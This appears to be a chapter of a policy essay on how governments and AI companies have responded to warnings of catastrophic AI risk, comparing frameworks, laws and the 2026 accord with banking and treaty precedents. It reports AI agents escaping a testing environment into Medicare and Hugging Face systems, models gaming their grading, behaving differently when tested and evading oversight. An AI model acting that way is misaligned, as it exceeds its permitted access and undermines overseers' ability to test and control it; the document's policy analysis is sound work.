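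The linguist Emily Bender makes a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says that it began as a marketing term, and that people who speak of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Her argument is a good reason to distrust vague claims about what "AI" will do, but it is a weaker objection to Christiano's warning, which concerns particular systems that already write code and carry out long tasks on their own.

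Some well-informed people disagree less than these camps suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil were supposed to take opposite sides. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, leading to AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, but disagreed about how well future AI would treat people and how much people can infer about that from current models, which mostly seem nice.

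### The five questions

| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Not yet known | No mass death or irreversible loss of control has occurred |
| Mechanism | Partly | Models game their grading and react to tests, but nobody has seen this lead to a takeover |
| Timing | Partly | Good was too early, and Christiano's three years end in November 2029 |
| Scale | Not yet known | The predictions range from a loss of control to extinction |
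| Remedy | Partly | Developers could pause, but nobody knows how to control a superintelligence |

Christiano's version is more specific about time than almost any of the older warnings because it gives a deadline and a probability. Bohr gave neither for the arms race. The warning about AI also has unusual support from the people who make the product. CFC manufacturers lobbied against controls for years, but OpenAI has said that the industry has not solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). This support is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that warn about how powerful their products may become are also advertising them.

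The path from evidence to catastrophe is less specific for AI than it was for ozone loss or orbital debris. In 1974 nobody had measured any loss of ozone, but a chlorine atom destroys ozone in the same way in a laboratory as in the stratosphere. No known law determines whether a model that cheats on a coding test will turn into one that would seize power if it could. Kessler and Cour-Palais could calculate a collision rate from a catalogue of satellites, and others could check the arithmetic. Christiano's 10% is a judgement, and someone with the same evidence can reasonably arrive at 1%.

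A pause is also an incomplete remedy, because it would give developers time to improve their security but would not make a superintelligence safe. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find a better one during the intelligence explosion itself. By contrast, people who warned about nuclear waste could propose burying it in salt beds.

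## What governments and companies have done about AI warnings, 2015 to 2026

Governments and companies began responding to warnings of catastrophic AI risk before any catastrophe had happened, but most of the measures they have adopted are voluntary. Getting them to believe the warnings has been easier than getting them to adopt measures, and a company that believes a warning can still have strong reasons to keep building. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

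It is harder to tell what politicians believe. President Trump signed an accord on AI safety that month but promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology.

### Company pledges, 2015 to 2024

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In its 2018 charter, it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Google promised the same year not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter to ask laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did so.

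In July 2023, the White House obtained more detailed promises from seven companies. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records the pledges, which included testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller immediately pointed out that the pledges called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more signatories in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024.

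In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Most companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have had good security that they did not describe, so the scores are better evidence of openness than of safety.

President Biden also issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Federal agencies finished all the work due within 270 days on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump was able to revoke the order on his own, and did so on his first day in office in January 2025.

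At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They agreed to set limits above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks, though not all twelve were among the original sixteen.

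### Safety frameworks and their revisions

A safety framework ties safeguards to what a model can do. A company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests every new model against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company must put stronger safeguards in place before releasing the model, or in some cases before training it further.

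Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It applied the framework's stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give substantial help to someone making such weapons. It added filters against dangerous requests and tightened its security, which kept a costly promise that nobody could have enforced.

A company that makes safety promises about its AI also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can change the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its rules to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change and still be more careful than the rival. In September 2025 Google DeepMind strengthened its framework by adding thresholds for manipulation and covering models that might resist being switched off. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its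 promise to stop on its own if its safeguards were not ready, but added regular public risk reports and more outside review.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had a reasonable argument for loosening their promises: a careful company that stops alone may just let a careless one take the lead. This is a typical collective action problem. But if companies' promises lapse when a competitor breaks its own, the least careful company has a great deal of influence over the others.

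### Government institutes and binding laws

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Both test models, mostly by agreement with the companies, and neither has had the legal power to stop a release. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a less strict law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers. New York has adopted a similar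 law that takes effect in January 2027.

SB 53 makes the voluntary frameworks partly enforceable, because California's attorney general can sue a company for violating its own framework. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start that month, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement was a retreat, but the postponed duties mostly concern discrimination and faulty products, so it matters less for catastrophic AI risk.

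The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten and a half minutes. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For the same company, that would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

Both laws also identify the most powerful models largely by the computing power used to train them. If better methods cut the computing power needed for the same abilities to a third of the previous year's level each year, developers could match a model just above California's limit today with a ninth of the computing power in two years, and the new model would fall outside the law. Lawmakers can lower the limit, but they would have to keep lowering it as methods improve.

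| Measure | Binding | Who enforces it | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | No | Nobody | Partly |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Nobody | Many companies published frameworks |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| EU duties for powerful general models | Yes | European Commission | In force since August 2025 |
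| EU duties for high-risk uses | Yes | Mostly national authorities | Postponed |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | The companies' own boards | First deadlines on 31 December |
| Three bills in Congress | Would be | Commerce Department | Not passed |

### The incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into computer systems outside the company. One entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Others got out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had reached outside systems during tests.

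*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin's 2026 report on OpenAI's investigation, describes how one of the company's teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI admitted that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

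Two employees had also told senior executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to meet release dates, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

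According to this account, it was an action failure inside a single company. The account calls for some caution, because the employees spoke anonymously and nobody has counted how many other internal warnings led to no action. But missing a release date has immediate consequences, and an executive who ignores a warning is usually not penalized.

Disclosure was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent got into the portal on 19 June and that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by writing to an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. California's 15-day rule would probably not have helped, because it mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a model deceiving its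 developer.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused some of its work on new models and delayed the release of one called Astra, though it had released Astra models by December. On 16 September it published six cases of models behaving in unexpected or unauthorised ways and promised to disclose such cases more systematically. The new policy covers attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the later cases "critical" but found and disclosed them only months after they happened.

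A growing list of cases may mean that OpenAI is looking harder, not that its models are getting worse. If the company that disclosed the most also lost the most customers, its rivals would learn to disclose less.

Australia's government reacted most strongly. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech to the United Nations. In November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI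 model from causing harm. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor.

The Medicare breach looks like a focusing event, since the Australian government announced a remedy within two months. But Australia does not expect to legislate until 2027, and voters and politicians may lose interest before then. Its regulator could also do little about a model that an American company is still training in the United States.

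In Washington, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
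2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

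The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some in December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They must form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

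These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges, but Avani Desai sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks the old question of who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same weakness, but its auditors at least work to common standards and answer to a regulator.

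### Three bills in Congress and the fight over preemption

Congress had started work on AI before the incidents became public. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft of 4 June by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced a version of it, the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and incident reports and set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

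By September, members of both parties were asking for votes on AI bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to take up their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), and a group led by Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

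The incidents may have done more to strengthen the proposals than to get them passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
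| Main feature | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release of an advanced model | Binding standards, and limits on how fast abilities grow |
| Republican backers | None | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. In 2025 the House had voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that ban by 99 votes to 1. The technology industry has kept lobbying for a single national rule. A political fund called Leading the Future, whose backers include the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor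 one. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

Without preemption of state laws, the bills appeal more to people who want strict rules, but they may lose the support of businesses and most Republicans, as in the long dispute over a general privacy law. Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

Congress also has little time, because bills expire when a Congress ends and any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues predict that Democrats will then control Congress, but the president could still veto a bill. A poll by the same publication found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down, but Healy and Malhotra's study of disaster spending suggests that they may not vote on that issue.

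### Why companies find it hard to slow down

An invented example shows why a company may skip safety work that is worth doing. Suppose two more months of testing a model would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales and reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $300 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $30 billion. The testing would reduce the expected damage by $3 billion, but it would save the company only $300 million on average, so the company releases the model without it.

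The case for the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act is that a company would do the testing if the law made it pay for all the damage. But liability works only up to the amount a company can pay, and after a catastrophe that killed much of humanity, there might be nobody left to sue. Liability should therefore do more to prevent accidents like the Medicare breach, or considerably worse ones, than to prevent extinction.

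Companies could instead agree to slow down together, but that might break competition law. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one.

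The suit looks weak if public statements are its only evidence, because American courts require proof of an agreement and usually protect companies that ask the government for regulation. A private deal to delay new models would be much riskier, so the law may well stop companies from arranging a slowdown without the government, though it does little to stop them from calling for one.

Employees may also act as a check on AI companies, but their position has become less certain. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. All three dispute this. Korbak told the Associated Press that the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising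 safety concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. The three also wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could be true even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals. California's whistleblower protection may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

### International control

Governments have done much less internationally than at home. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 said little about such dangers, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on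 AI, neither of which can give orders.

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. No treaty yet limits how capable a company may make a model or lets foreign inspectors check.

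The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side would give up its advantage first, and the United States and China have a similar problem with AI. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium ore, because very few companies can make them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, mainly to stay ahead. This may make it harder to persuade China that jointly counting chips would benefit both countries.

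### Is the warning being ignored?

Governments have responded to warnings about AI. The first binding duties aimed at severe risks from powerful models came in 2025, eleven years after Bostrom's 2014 book, if that counts as the first full warning. The delay is 74 years if counted from Turing's 1951 lecture, but for most of that time there was nothing to regulate. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after scientists warned about ozone loss, and by then the ozone hole had already appeared. Governments have also set up institutes to test whether AI can escape human control, which they had never done for any earlier technology.

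Whether the response is early enough depends on when the danger arrives. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would start in January 2029, about ten months before the end of the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover. If the median expert is right to expect artificial general intelligence around 2050, those measures would start about two decades before it arrives.

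The response also weakens from one stage to the next. Nearly every leading company has accepted that the danger is real and adopted some kind of framework, but OpenAI continued its tests after its own staff objected to how the company was monitoring them. Binding measures mostly require companies to publish, assess and report, and do much less to define when a company must stop.

### Could more regulation do harm?

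Opponents of stricter rules have some good arguments. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Rules made too early can put the wrong measure into law, as limits on computing power may already have done. They can also favour large companies that can afford lawyers, as the GDPR seems to have done for a time. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

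These arguments are much stronger against rules for thousands of ordinary uses of AI than against rules for the most advanced models. Only a handful of companies build those models, and the six that signed the accord have already promised to hire auditors. Making that promise binding would cost them little extra if they mean to keep it, and would stop a less careful rival from gaining an advantage by breaking it.

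It is harder to judge whether every advanced model should need a licence. Licensing could delay useful medicines and software, and officials may be no better than the companies at recognising a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the choice is partly between approval under published rules and approval without them, and companies might prefer the rules.

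## Arrangements that turn a warning into action, and their use for AI

Officials mostly accepted the warnings about nuclear waste, privacy and orbital debris but did too little about them, which is a reason to look for arrangements that make measures easier to adopt or harder to avoid. Governments have set up offices to study new technologies, passed laws that require regulators to act at a fixed point, signed weak agreements that they could tighten later, and drafted plans before a crisis. The results have been mixed, and fast technical change would make some of these arrangements much less useful.

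### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Members disliked depending on the executive branch for technical advice, which often came from the scientists who would spend the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office, and committee chairs could ask it for studies. Its reports compared options without recommending one.

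OTA produced about 750 reports and other documents. They included studies of nuclear waste in 1985, privacy in federal computer records in 1986 and orbital debris in 1990. Congress did regulate the matching of federal records in 1988, but it passed no general privacy law, and in 1987 it had dropped every candidate site for a nuclear waste repository except Yucca Mountain. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, a report occasionally had an identifiable impact. The effect of most reports was probably small or hard to trace.

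Critics complained that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies, took too long and favoured the Democrats. Some studies took 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes decided before they arrived. The charge of bias drew on a 1984 paper in which OTA expressed doubts about President Reagan's planned missile shield. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied that OTA had said the technology would not work as claimed because that was plainly true.

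Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, set out to shrink the government and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the next year. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that the office was widely praised for its impartial advice but little known to the public. Closing it saved only about $22 million a year, but few voters were likely to object.

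GAO, the congressional audit office, took over some of OTA's work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then opened a larger science office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money.

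An office like OTA mainly makes warnings more accurate and easier to believe. In the four-stage model, with the same invented rates, perfect accuracy and perfect belief would together raise the chance of success only from about 7% to 10%.

A revived OTA would also struggle to keep up with AI. If Congress received an 18-month study in December 2026, the work would have begun in June 2025, before AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The British and American testing institutes can examine a new model much faster. A revived OTA would be more useful on questions that change slowly, such as which agency should have the power to stop a release and how companies could appeal.

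### Prompt corrective action: a trigger written into law

Bank regulators face a problem like that of the mayor who gets no credit for a flood barrier. They are blamed at once for closing a weak bank, but if they wait, they may get lucky and see it recover. After many savings institutions failed in the 1980s, critics accused regulators of waiting too long. In 1991 Congress limited regulators' discretion with a rule called prompt corrective action.

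The rule depends on a bank's capital, which is roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose anything. The table shows one of the main ratios, capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The required steps come from the U.S. Code.

| Category | Capital ratio in 2011 | What follows |
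|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special limits |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must take at least one further step, such as forcing a sale of shares or dismissing managers |
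| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less | The regulator appoints a receiver within 90 days, unless it documents a better course and the deposit insurer agrees |

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Regulators may also choose to treat a bank as one category lower if they find its practices unsafe.

The rule did badly in its first big test. Of the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories from 2006 to September 2010, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a threshold. The median loss was about 28% of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29% at those that had not. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO found that the process might have reduced losses by one to three percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from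 chance.

The main problem was that capital is a late indicator. Suppose a bank has $90 million of capital and $1 billion of assets, and borrowers stop repaying $60 million of its loans. Its capital ratio stays at 9% until it records the losses, and by then the bank may be too weak to save. In early 2008, unpaid loans and repossessed property already made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.3% at healthy banks.

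Regulators had put more than 80% of the 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed on a watch list, a median of 631 days before they failed. But listing a bank did not oblige anyone to act, and the law required action only when it was usually too late. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the last days.

People knew about this weakness from the start. In a report from 1991, the year Congress passed the law, GAO described capital as a lagging indicator and found that regulators should have been more aggressive in 37 of 72 sampled cases. In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider other triggers, and they generally agreed.

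Then Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Both banks had strong capital measures the year before, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap*, although supervisors had recorded concerns as early as 2018. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO asked Congress to require triggers based on signs other than capital, such as poor management or too many loans of one kind. Congress had not done so by February 2026.

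The OCC and FDIC have since narrowed their focus. Their joint rule defines an unsafe practice mainly by the financial harm it is likely to cause. It took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC (2026) says that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documents. The change may spare banks some pointless paperwork, but weak risk management helped to bring down both banks in 2023.

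The rule still has some value. A Federal Reserve official, in a letter quoted in American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*, conceded that the triggers lag but argued that they get failing banks closed promptly and consistently. State regulators also find it easier to resist political pressure when the law requires a closure, and many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies showing that failed banks lost a larger share of their assets in the 2008 crisis than before the rule existed. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule because the crisis was unusually severe.

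### Triggers based on AI tests

Company safety frameworks already tie safeguards to test results, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. A law modelled on prompt corrective action would require a regulator to set the thresholds and to act when a model crossed one.

Tests of what a model can do may lag in the same way as capital. A company can fully test a model only once it exists, and by then employees may be using it and thieves may be able to steal it. Better safeguards also take time to build. The threshold therefore has to be well below the level that is actually dangerous:

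threshold = dangerous score − (monthly progress × months needed to prepare) − possible test error

Suppose a test score of 80 is dangerous, scores rise by 4 points a month, safeguards take six months to build, and the test may understate a model's ability by 10 points. The threshold for starting work on safeguards should then be 80 − 24 − 10 = 46. If scores rise by 8 points a month instead, it should be 22. Many harmless models would score above 22, so faster progress means either starting too late or spending heavily on safeguards for models that don't need them.

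How low to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a strict threshold catches all five dangerous models in a group of 100 and delays 20 harmless ones, while a loose threshold catches only two of the dangerous models and delays one harmless one. The strict threshold catches three more dangerous models but delays 19 more harmless ones, so it is better if missing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as delaying a harmless one. That is clearly true if the danger is a catastrophe, but it might not be for ordinary fraud or software faults.

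The banking record also suggests tying triggers to warning signs that appear earlier than test scores. The OpenAI staff who saw agents reaching the internet without permission in 2026 were free to continue the test, just as regulators with a watch list were free not to act. An automatic rule could have required the company to stop the test and tell a regulator. But a company may look less hard for bad behaviour if finding it stops more tests, so the rule would also need outside inspectors and protection for employees who report problems.

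Two other difficulties could be worse for AI than for banks. The first is that some AI models behave differently when they detect what a test measures. A bank can delay recording a loss, but its capital does not change because an examiner is watching. The second is that regulators may hesitate to apply the rule to the largest firms. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and the government may be reluctant to stop any of them.

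### Agreements that start weak and tighten

Governments often cannot agree on strong measures while the evidence is uncertain. A weak agreement is easier to join, and it can set up shared measurements and regular meetings, so members don't have to start again when the evidence improves.

Agreeing in stages worked for acid rain. In 1979 more than 30 countries in Europe and North America signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders, without promising any specific cuts. The convention supported a shared monitoring network, which showed how much of each country's pollution came from its neighbours. In 1985 many members agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, and in 1994 they adopted a separate target for each country, based partly on how much acid the land could absorb. Europe's sulphur emissions have fallen by more than 80% since 1980, although a switch from coal to gas accounts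 for part of this.

Climate agreements have followed a similar path with less success. The 1992 framework convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 asks each country for a stronger pledge every five years but lets the country decide what to pledge. Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest pledges. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1992. Cutting them is much harder than replacing CFCs, but the Paris Agreement also lacks a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets members tighten existing cuts by a vote that binds them all.

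The White House accord on AI has tightened once, when it gained deadlines in December. But it has no procedure for tightening further, and the companies can leave. Voluntary promises can also get weaker, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks partly did.

One way to prevent this would be to make tightening automatic unless members vote to stop it. If a stricter standard needs approval from four bodies, each with an independent 50% chance of agreeing, it has about a 6% chance of passing. If it takes effect unless all four vote against it, the chance rises to about 94%. California's limit on computing power, for example, could fall by a set percentage each year unless a regulator found a reason to keep it unchanged. Persuading a legislature to accept such a rule would be difficult, because opponents would also see that it makes stricter standards more likely.

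### Plans drafted before a crisis

In early 2008, the American investment bank Bear Stearns was close to collapse, and the Treasury had neither the money nor the legal power to rescue the whole banking system. Two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, drafted a plan for an emergency, with options that included buying bad mortgage assets from banks and putting government money directly into the banks. They and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson showed it to Ben Bernanke, the head of the Federal Reserve, in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

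Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September. The Treasury then asked Congress for $700 billion to buy assets that banks could not easily sell (Swagel, 2009). The House rejected the bill on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and a revised bill became law on 3 October, 18 days after the bankruptcy. Ten days later the Treasury announced that it would put money directly into banks instead (Calomiris and Khan, 2015, *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*).

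This is a good example of a ready plan becoming policy quickly, but the panic probably did more than the plan to persuade Congress. Calomiris and Khan credit the fall in share prices with weakening some of the opposition. The plan helped mainly because officials had already compared the options, which made it easier to change course in October. The crisis had already begun, so the plan limited the harm rather than preventing it.

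Having a plan ready can also lead to bad laws, because a frightened legislature may adopt whatever proposal is ready, even if it doesn't fit the problem. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress took only 45 days to pass the Patriot Act, which included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years.

For AI, the bills now before Congress could serve as plans ready to adopt after an incident. A government also needs simpler preparations, such as a list of whom to call, a way to reach every large data centre, and clear authority to order a model shut down. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a public tip inbox, which suggests that nobody had prepared even the contact details. An AI emergency might not leave 18 days to pass a law, so legislators would have to grant the shutdown authority beforehand. Ready plans also don't help if a catastrophe comes without a smaller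 incident first.

### Which AI problems need work now

Some people who expect superintelligence think most preparation for it is pointless. If it is aligned with human interests, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can, and if it is not, those problems will not matter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some work. They see little point in searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, and they think most work on nanotechnology can wait. But they give several reasons to start early on other problems.

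Some challenges arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company, and a later superintelligence might then belong to that group. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone can use it to reliably defend against them.

In other cases the opportunity to act closes early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and later governments may inherit them. Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Such a deal would need a way to hold the winner to it, and the United States and the Soviet Union failed to solve a similar problem in 1946. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could eventually help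 to verify and enforce treaties.

A chance to act can also pass because a response takes a long time to prepare. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn the subject, and the people in charge at the decisive moment may have taken office years earlier. Judged by lead time, a system for inspecting data centres in several countries should come before a law on robot property rights.

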